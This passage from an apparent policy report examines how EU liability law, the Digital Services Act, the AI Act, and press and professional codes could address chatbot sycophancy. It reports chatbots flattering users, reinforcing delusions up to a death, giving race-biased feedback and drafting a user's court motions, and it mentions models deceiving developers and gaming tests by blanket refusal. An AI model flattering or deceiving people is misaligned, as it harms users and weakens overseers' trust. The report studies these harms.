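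The firm is liable for the whole app, including a defective model inside it. The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the firm's instructions, for example if the model gave balanced advice until the firm used a system prompt to make it support every decision. Because the developer is American, the user could also sue the company that imported the model into the EU, or the developer's authorized representative there.

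A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. This might apply to a business that retrained a general model for counselling. The user can claim from an app store only if the store led customers to think that it, or a trader under its control, was providing the app, and then fails to name a responsible company within a month. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. If the firm had built its app on such a model, the user could sue the firm but not the model's developers.

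If both the firm and the developer are liable, the user can claim the whole €20,000 from either of them. She has to show that the finished app was defective, but not how much of the flattery came from the training rather than the prompt. If she collects everything from the firm and the developer's fair share is 60%, the firm can try to recover €12,000 from the developer. If their contract caps such claims at €5,000, the firm bears the other €15,000. No contract between them can reduce what the user receives. In California, by contrast, each defendant would generally pay only its own share of the damages for suffering.

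She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and a company responsible for them. This helps people who are slow to trace a harm to its source. But her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, whatever she knew. The limit is 25 years if she could not sue in time because the injury was slow to appear. The extension may not help someone whose anxiety was obvious from the start but who took 11 years to suspect the app.

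### When does a changing model reach the market?

The dates are harder to apply to software that keeps being updated. If the firm had released its app in March 2026, the old law would normally still apply. But a substantially modified product counts as new, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns businesses that an update could therefore bring an older app under the new law.

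Product safety rules may define when an update is substantial. If they don't, an update is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Turning a mood diary into a chatbot that gives advice would probably qualify, but switching to a slightly more agreeable model might not.

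Slight changes can add up, though. Suppose the app wrongly agrees with users in 10% of conversations at first, and each monthly update adds one percentage point. After a year the rate is 22%, although no single update made much difference. The directive doesn't settle whether a court should compare the app with its first version or judge each update separately. The reference to "original" performance suggests comparing it with the first version, but the firm could answer that the definition concerns "a modification", meaning a single update.

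The problem is smaller for an app released under the new law. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release, but not if it came from software within their control, including updates. Updates count as within a manufacturer's control even if it allows somebody else to supply them. If the developer replaced the model behind the wellness app, the firm would probably be liable for any resulting defect, even if nobody had told it about the change.

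Minor updates don't restart the ten-year period either. If the firm released its app in January 2027 and never substantially modified it, someone who first used it in 2038 might already be too late to sue over that year's model. Courts could avoid this odd result by treating each new model as a new product.

### Where the claim ends

Suppose the same user asks the app whether to leave a secure job and open a pottery studio. The app approves, she resigns, and the studio loses €40,000. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she has no claim under it, even if the developer's own tests prove that the app flattered her. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise have to pay for injuries to people but not for money an agent loses. If the app's replies had instead made her clinically depressed and unable to work, she could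 recover her lost wages, because the loss would result from an injury.

A false belief that the app has reinforced isn't covered damage either. If the app helps convince her that her medicine is poisonous, she has no claim until she stops taking it and becomes ill. The student whose paper was rejected has no claim. Students who receive less useful comments because of their race don't have one either, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the directive.

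These people can still use national laws on contracts, consumer protection or negligence. But they would lose the directive's help with evidence, and in a negligence case they would have to prove that a company was at fault.

### The law the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such negligence claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that claimants could have requested this evidence before suing. The proposal could have helped with some losses that product liability law doesn't cover. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants discriminated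 against by an AI system.

It would probably have done less for the woman with the pottery studio. She would still have needed to prove fault, and to do so under a national negligence law that compensates purely financial loss. French law does so fairly readily, while German law mostly does not. The disclosure rule would have helped her only if the app counted as high-risk. Verfassungsblog notes that a recital appeared to exclude damage "caused by a human assessment" when an AI system had only provided information or a recommendation. A company could easily have argued that she made the decision herself. Courts might have read the exclusion narrowly where the AI had heavily shaped a person's judgement, but flattery would have been a difficult case.

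The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and formally did so that October. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) notes that the technology industry was pushing for simpler rules at the time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). That is a weak reason to withdraw it, because negligence law already differs from country to country.

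BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, wanted stronger rules and complained in 2022 that people harmed by AI services would still have to prove fault. In an open letter to the Commission, civil society groups also protested the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive.

The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook. But in Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei points out that fines under that law can punish a company without compensating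 anyone. The charger comparison fits the wellness app well, and the new product liability law already covers that case, but it fits the pottery studio poorly because the loss there is purely financial and follows from the user's own choice.

Lawyers who advise businesses also have concerns about the law that survived. In *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Faegre Drinker warns that differences between the national versions may lead to forum shopping, where claimants sue in whichever country suits them best. The presumptions favour claimants in every country, and the recitals justify this by saying that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people injured by them. To rely on the difficulty of proving a defect or causal link, claimants must also show that it is likely.

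### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had consulted the public on a draft, but as of December 4 its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

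The delay matters because a directive binds private companies only through national law. In a country that is late to pass its law, a user would at first have to rely on the old rules, although courts must interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The new laws will also differ somewhat between countries. The directive lets manufacturers escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but countries may disallow this defence, and Finland will continue to do so. Where it is allowed, the defence would be weak for flattery, which researchers have been measuring for years, but stronger for a subtle distortion that nobody has yet thought to test for. Finland and Sweden also propose to let claimants use the presumptions when proof is difficult but not excessively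 so. The directive generally forbids countries from being more generous to claimants than it is, so courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

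## What must companies look for under platform and AI regulation?

Regulation can make a company look for harm that nobody has complained about. This makes it better suited to flattery than liability law, which helps people who know that a product has hurt them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for online services, and the AI Act does it for AI models and the products built on them. China and several American states have narrower rules about emotional dependence or catastrophic accidents.

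### A yearly cycle for ChatGPT

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service subject to these duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

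At least once a year, OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society that arise from the service's design, functioning or use. The DSA lists four groups of them:

- illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to children, or (if serious) to people's physical and mental well-being

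OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. An independent auditor paid by the company checks its compliance every year. The Commission can demand information and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

Some subtle distortions fit this list well. A chatbot that encourages a delusion can seriously harm someone's mental well-being. One that criticizes students' essays less thoroughly after learning their race, as the models tested by Tan and colleagues often did, may affect their right to equal treatment.

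Overpraise is harder to classify. In an earlier example, flattery affected everyone slightly, which left another 0.5% of people so unwilling to admit fault that it damaged their relationships. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), so an effect of that size would damage the relationships of about 800,000 more people. OpenAI could call the effect trivial because it barely changes most users, or systemic because it changes so many, and the DSA sets no numerical threshold for deciding which it is.

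The public may wait a long time to learn which view OpenAI takes. The first assessment is due by January 2027, but the company doesn't have to publish it until three months after receiving the auditor's report, which may take a year. People might not learn about flattery by an early-2027 model until the spring of 2028, by which time OpenAI may have replaced that model several times.

A company must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. MLex reported before the designation that the DSA's duties could slow OpenAI's model updates. But OpenAI would first have to recognize that an update was likely to have such an impact. The update it withdrew in April 2025 had scored well on its safety tests, so the company might have decided it needed no new assessment.

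Outside researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures taken against them. They could ask for data on how often ChatGPT flattered people before and after each update, or for the results of an A/B test like the one that led OpenAI to launch the April update. The company could object that this would expose trade secrets. Other researchers can use only publicly accessible data, which won't help much because most conversations are private. The right to request data also doesn't let researchers make OpenAI run a randomized trial.

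### Does ordinary chat count?

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. But ChatGPT doesn't need to search the web to tell a student that an introduction is probably clear enough. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. The DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published EU user figures count only search.

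OpenAI must assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system, which would bring it into the assessment. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. However, they compare the designation to that of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not on its messaging.

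In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued before the designation that even chat without web access is a form of search. A model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge and returns it on request, so they think it does the job of a search engine's index. They also worry that chatbots may weaken people's habit of checking, because a chatbot gives one coherent answer where a search engine would give several sources to compare.

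The legal scholar Joan Barata objects that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he distinguishes tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument works best for questions of fact and is much weaker for the student, who has pasted in a draft that isn't on the web and wants an opinion on it.

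For flattery, the "related system" argument is more promising, because search answers and ordinary replies can come from the same model. If ChatGPT tends to pick web sources that support what a user wants to hear, the cause may be training that also affects how it assesses drafts. A serious investigation of either problem would then involve the other. OpenAI could still try to correct only the search answers, for instance with a separate system prompt, and under a narrow reading of the DSA, that would be enough.

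The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. But platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so, as Stan points out, the label might have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content.

None of this applies to the small firm with the writing assistant. It has far fewer than 45 million users, and it rents its model directly instead of using ChatGPT. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission has indicated that large models could fall under the DSA when companies build them into a designated service. The same model might therefore need a yearly audit as part of ChatGPT but not as part of the writing assistant.

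### When flattery becomes illegal manipulation

The AI Act's prohibitions apply to products of any size. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if these techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that distort people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

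A company may breach the ban even if it never meant to flatter anyone, because the ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also recognize that a model can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone intending it. A regulator would still have to show that agreeing with someone was a manipulative technique and not just poor advice.

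The guidelines include cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, and the Act's recitals mention harms that build up over time. The user whose anxiety grew worse over months of using the wellness app could therefore have a good argument even if no single reply did much damage. The woman with the pottery studio could have one too, because significant harm can be financial, although a fine would not get her money back.

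The idea of harm accumulating over time fits these two women better than it fits a million students who each revise slightly less. The guidelines, which don't bind the courts, consider the scale of a harm, but someone would still have to explain why many small losses to unrelated people add up to a significant harm.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments added two prohibited practices and rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on manipulation still stands. They mainly delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems. For stand-alone systems, those duties now begin on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes education among the areas affected.

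### What a developer must pass on

The AI Act also addresses how little a firm may know about the model it rents. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give the firms that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A tendency to flatter is surely a limitation, but the Act doesn't list sycophancy test results among the required contents, which include the model's architecture, licence and acceptable uses.

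A firm would be in a stronger position if its product were classed as high-risk. An assistant that a university uses to evaluate what students have learned would probably qualify. From December 2027, the firm would need to manage risks throughout the product's life and have a written agreement with the developer covering the required information and technical access. It could use that agreement to ask how the model responds to hints from users. An assistant that only comments on papers before researchers submit them to conferences would probably not qualify, although it might flatter people just as much.

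The Act places further duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it treats as possible sources of systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). These developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, explains how.

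The code specifies four risks that its signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A propaganda campaign clearly fits this description. Flattery also reaches a large population, but it pushes different people in different directions, each towards what they already wanted, and it usually isn't part of anyone's strategy.

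### Systemic risk in merged services

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) reluctantly conclude that this excludes a risk that is about as high in ordinary models. They give the example of false statements, which the Act may not cover because they become less common as models improve, even though better models can make a false statement more convincing.

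The same gap could leave flattery uncovered. A developer could argue that flattery is mainly a problem in weaker models, and point out that user profiles made GPT-4o Mini much more agreeable but barely affected the more capable Claude 4.6 Opus. A regulator could answer that the best models have more users, who also trust them more.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's approach because it has no such restriction. They would judge systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it spreads through complex connections. They don't apply these criteria to flattery. Flattery would easily meet the criterion of scale, and it could spread through every product built on the same model. Harm to society beyond individual losses would be harder to establish. It might occur if people became so used to praise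 that universities and workplaces could no longer rely on frank criticism, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

Hacker and colleagues worry most about services that merge AI with a platform, because each can make the other's faults worse. Companies often assess them separately, testing the model for safety and the platform for harmful content. The researchers want one assessment that covers how the AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the AI's, and what new risks the combination creates. In the example of the three companies, this assessment would have revealed a total tilt of 10.

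The present rules make such a test less likely. When a developer builds a model into a service designated under the DSA, the AI Act's recitals presume that the DSA assessment also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. If OpenAI assessed only ChatGPT's search function and relied on this presumption for the whole model, ordinary chat might get no proper assessment under either law. The Commission could reject this because the exception covers risks outside the DSA, but someone would have to identify the risk first.

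### Rules about dependence

Some newer rules deal more directly with chatbots that keep people attached. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

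An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law requires interruptions in long conversations but does not limit the chatbot behavior that makes them hard to leave. It also exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, so the writing assistant would probably not count as a companion.

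China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The draft bars companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They must assess how dependent their users are, step in when someone shows signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions.

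The ban on designing for dependence addresses the cause of flattery more directly than a reminder does, because it concerns what companies optimize for. But its effect depends on what counts as a goal. In April 2025, OpenAI could have said truthfully that it wanted to improve ChatGPT's personality, not make users dependent. Measuring dependence also requires a company to monitor people's emotions closely, which puts their privacy at risk.

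App stores have rules for chatbots too, but these are mostly about offensive content. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. This doesn't help against flattery, because users won't report a compliment they believe. Apple makes developers responsible for the chatbots in their apps, which must have a way to filter objectionable material. The DSA could put some pressure on both stores. The Commission designated them as very large online platforms in 2023, so they must assess the systemic risks of their services, which might include a popular app that harms its users' mental health.

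### What triggers an incident report

Other laws require companies to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. The table compares an assistant that overpraises an essay with a chatbot that encourages a user's delusion until the user dies.

| Law | What triggers a report | Overpraised essay | Death after a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | No | Probably |
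| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or from loss of control over one; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | No | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | No | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents of a similar kind | No | Probably not |

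The AI Act is the only one of the four that might cover a milder distortion. If a model gave students worse feedback because of their race, and this broke equality law, the breach could be reportable even if no one was injured. For now, the duty to report applies mainly to developers of the most advanced models. It will extend to makers of high-risk products when the rules for those products take effect.

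In California, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If flattery cost 10 million people $200 each, the $2 billion loss would not qualify, because it would not come from one incident or from any of the listed dangers. The American laws were meant for catastrophes, so leaving out problems with essays is not a flaw. But they probably would not require a report of a death like the one in *Raine* either, and the authorities might first learn of it from a lawsuit.

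### Who decides what the risk is

The DSA requires companies to look for risks before an incident occurs, but it leaves the first decision about what to look for to them. In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin writes that the listed risks are so broad that a company has to choose which problems to assess, how to define them and what to do about them. Regulators and researchers then depend on data the company produced. Griffin argues that this lets companies shape how everyone else understands a risk, and favours small adjustments over changes to the business itself.

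Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' checkable mistakes in 2% of its answers and quietly avoids criticizing their abilities in another 12%. The company defines sycophancy as only the first fault and cuts it to 1%. It can correctly report that it has halved sycophancy, and an auditor who accepts the definition can confirm this. But the share of answers with either fault has fallen only from 14% to 13%. The company could choose this definition in good faith, since most research also measures agreement with mistakes.

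Defenders of risk management reasonably reply that companies know their own systems best, and that a broad duty can cover faults legislators had never heard of. A fixed list of rules written in 2022, when the EU adopted the DSA, would hardly have covered chatbots. Mathias Vermeulen told Politico that binding duties might be "a tough reality check" for an industry used to voluntary frameworks, PYMNTS reports. Griffin also accepts that companies don't have "carte blanche", because auditors, regulators, researchers and campaigners can all dispute their choices. A company that expects such criticism, or a fine, has a reason to take a risk more seriously from the start.

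Griffin's own example shows how outsiders can get a risk recognized. The DSA's articles on systemic risk don't mention disinformation, yet officials and companies now treat it as one of the main risks because of years of work by researchers, journalists, politicians and campaigners. Flattery could gain the same recognition if enough people in these groups saw it as a danger.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) links chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs regardless of accuracy to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also identifies design and deployment decisions, rather than individual outputs, as the main drivers of harm. This supports asking companies what their training rewards instead of looking for one bad answer. But because the incidents it cites are severe, the report is better evidence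 that reinforcing delusions is a systemic risk than that overpraising essays is one.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that much of the report obscures those decisions. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment. Salvaggio replies that training on human feedback strengthened the tendency and that executives released the result. The wording could matter in a DSA assessment. If OpenAI wrote that its model had developed a habit of flattery, an auditor might ask only whether the habit was fading, but if it wrote that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, the auditor could ask who approved the change and what tests they had seen.

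## Could chatbots be held to editorial or professional standards?

A newspaper can mislead a million readers slightly without harming any of them enough to sue. In Britain it may still have to print a correction, because the press and broadcasting codes don't require proof of loss. Lawyers and doctors must serve their clients' and patients' interests, even when that means giving unwelcome news. A chatbot does some of the work of both newspapers and these professionals, since it writes for millions of people and advises each of them in private.

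### How the British press answers for a slanted report

Most of Britain's large newspaper publishers have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a complaints body that enforces a common code. The current version, published by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee as *The Code in full*, has applied since January 2025. It requires newspapers to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information". They may take sides, but they must distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. The word "distorted" matters because a report can distort events using only true statements.

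The code makes editors and publishers responsible for everything they publish, including work by outside contributors. An editor can't answer a complaint by blaming a freelance writer, whereas the companies behind a chatbot can blame each other. A reader can complain about a significant inaccuracy without having lost anything or appeared in the story. If IPSO finds a breach, it can require the publisher to run a correction or a longer ruling. IPSO decides the terms and placement, according to its *Due prominence in printed media*.

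According to IPSO's *A question of accuracy*, an inaccuracy is not in itself a breach, and a newspaper has to offer a correction only if the inaccuracy is significant in context. By that standard, one overgenerous sentence from a chatbot about a student's introduction would not require a correction.

Broadcasters have stricter rules because they need a licence. Ofcom (2019), which issues the licences, requires in its Broadcasting Code that news "in whatever form" be reported with due accuracy and presented with due impartiality. Broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not present every side of every argument. Ofcom's (2025) guidance on politicians who present the news still relies on this rule.

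Ofcom can consider a series of programmes as a whole when they cover controversial subjects. In 2019 it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes broadcast within six weeks, and the English courts upheld the decision. Ofcom did not have to identify a viewer RT had misled. This approach suits subtle distortions better than IPSO's, because a bias that seems trivial in one chatbot answer may be obvious across a thousand of them.

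In Britain, Ofcom also requires television broadcasters to keep content distinct from advertising, and an advertising code requires newspaper advertisements to be recognizable as such. Under the press code, journalists who write about shares in which they have a significant financial interest must disclose that interest to their editor.

| Safeguard | Newspaper or broadcaster | AI company |
|---|---|---|
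| Someone responsible | An editor or licence holder | Often nobody that users can identify |
| Standard | A code shared with competitors | Rules the company writes for its own models |
| Correction | Published where the audience will see it | Usually a new model, with no notice to people who received bad answers |
| Commercial pressure | Advertising kept apart from content | Users' ratings and return visits can shape the answers |
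| Outside complaints | IPSO or Ofcom | No equivalent for ordinary answers |

The first safeguard would be easy to transfer. *Section 3* of the BBC's editorial guidelines, which covers accuracy, already makes a senior editorial figure accountable for any AI the broadcaster uses. AI companies could name someone too, though Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the four they examined had done so on its website. Keeping commercial pressure out would be harder. No advertiser pays for flattery, so a label such as "sponsored" wouldn't apply to it. A company would have to stop the people who track return visits from deciding how agreeable the model should be.

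### When journalists graded chatbots

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested chatbots against editorial standards. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sources, context and the separation of opinion from fact. Of all the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

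The project followed up a smaller BBC study from February 2025. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37% in the later one. Companies have since replaced the models several times, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences.

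The study shows that editors in many countries can apply a common standard to a large sample of answers. It could not measure sycophancy, because the journalists did not vary what the questioner seemed to want. They could vary this by asking about a government's record once as a supporter and once as an opponent.

### What defamation law can reach

Defamation law protects reputations, so a claimant must show that a false statement damaged theirs or was of a kind the law presumes damaging. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist, which falsely described him as accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that did not mention him. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the claim. In May 2025, a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the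 answer as fact, partly because the journalist had received warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless and had suffered no loss.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case against Google. It sued in 2025 for at least $110 million, alleging that the AI summary above Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

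Wolf River can point to a specific false statement and to customers who acted on it. Flattery rarely involves either, and it usually improves the reader's reputation. A chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel may be unfair to the other person, but that person seldom sees the answer, and a court might treat it as opinion.

### A duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a duty that would not depend on an injured person. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry that such answers will gradually degrade knowledge in science, education and public life, which is close to cumulative harm as the term is used in this report.

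In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular sectors. They propose a wider duty for companies that provide language models, based on the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, and on a German case in which Google was held liable for its search suggestions. They want open, democratic processes to help decide what counts as truthful, so that the companies don't decide alone.

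How much this would reduce flattery depends on how broadly lawmakers define truth. A narrow duty would not cover the chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated, which misled people by selecting true facts. A duty that also covered bias and missing context might. But even a broad duty would be hard to apply to the student's case, because no fact settles whether an introduction is "probably clear enough".

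### Advisers who have to disappoint people

Professional duties address flattery more directly because they concern the adviser's judgement as well as the facts. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to use independent judgement and give candid advice. The official commentary adds that lawyers should be candid even when the client will dislike the advice. Investment advisers in the United States owe clients a duty of care, which includes learning enough about a client to give suitable advice, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first.

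A licensing body can discipline a lawyer who breaks these rules even if no client sues. Professionals don't always follow their rules. Doctors, for example, have often prescribed useless antibiotics to patients who expected them. But a doctor who does this is breaking a recognized standard, and there may be no such standard for a company whose chatbot flatters people.

A duty of care would require a writing assistant to read a student's draft before reassuring the student about it. A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from making the assistant more agreeable just to keep the student subscribed.

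### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts an insurer's allegations in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case because she had signed a release. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it replied that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

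The court refused. According to the complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case, all with ChatGPT's help, and then used it to bring a new claim against Nippon. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that the insurer sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

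RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but also argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Kalish accuses OpenAI of trying to benefit from two incompatible positions. They are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a tool can be useful without having intent, as a legal handbook is. Nippon's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model, not ChatGPT.

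Illinois has barred corporations from practising law since 1917, but Nippon's case depends on an earlier statute originally written for unlicensed individuals. As of October 9, 2026, the case was still pending and the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion.

*Designed to Agree*, the Stanford Law School post that proposed testing for sycophancy by varying what the user seems to want, divides such a conversation into four stages.

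| Stage | What the chatbot does | Example from this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the law with the user's facts in mind | What a signed release usually means |
| 2 | Applies the law to the user's own case | Whether this release prevents her from reopening hers |
| 3 | Changes its assessment to suit the user | Agreeing that her lawyer misled her because she seems to hope so |
| 4 | Recommends action or drafts a document | Writing the motion |

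The practice of law begins at the second stage, while sycophancy occurs at the third and makes the fourth more likely. A chatbot can therefore give unlicensed legal advice without flattering anyone. If Nippon wins on the ground that ChatGPT drafted court papers, the decision may not establish any duty to be candid.

The post's test isolates the third stage. A tester would submit the lawyer's letter with and without a hint that the user hopes the lawyer is wrong, then compare the answers' conclusions, the authorities they cite and how they treat unfavourable law. Suppose a chatbot advises that the settlement can be reopened in 10% of answers without the hint and 30% with it. The tester can detect a tilt from the 20-point difference without knowing the right answer. If the user had never signed a release, both percentages should rise sharply.

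The post recommends running the test over whole conversations, because a chatbot may resist one leading question but give in after several. It also counts a refusal as an answer, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse every difficult question.

### Medicine without a licence

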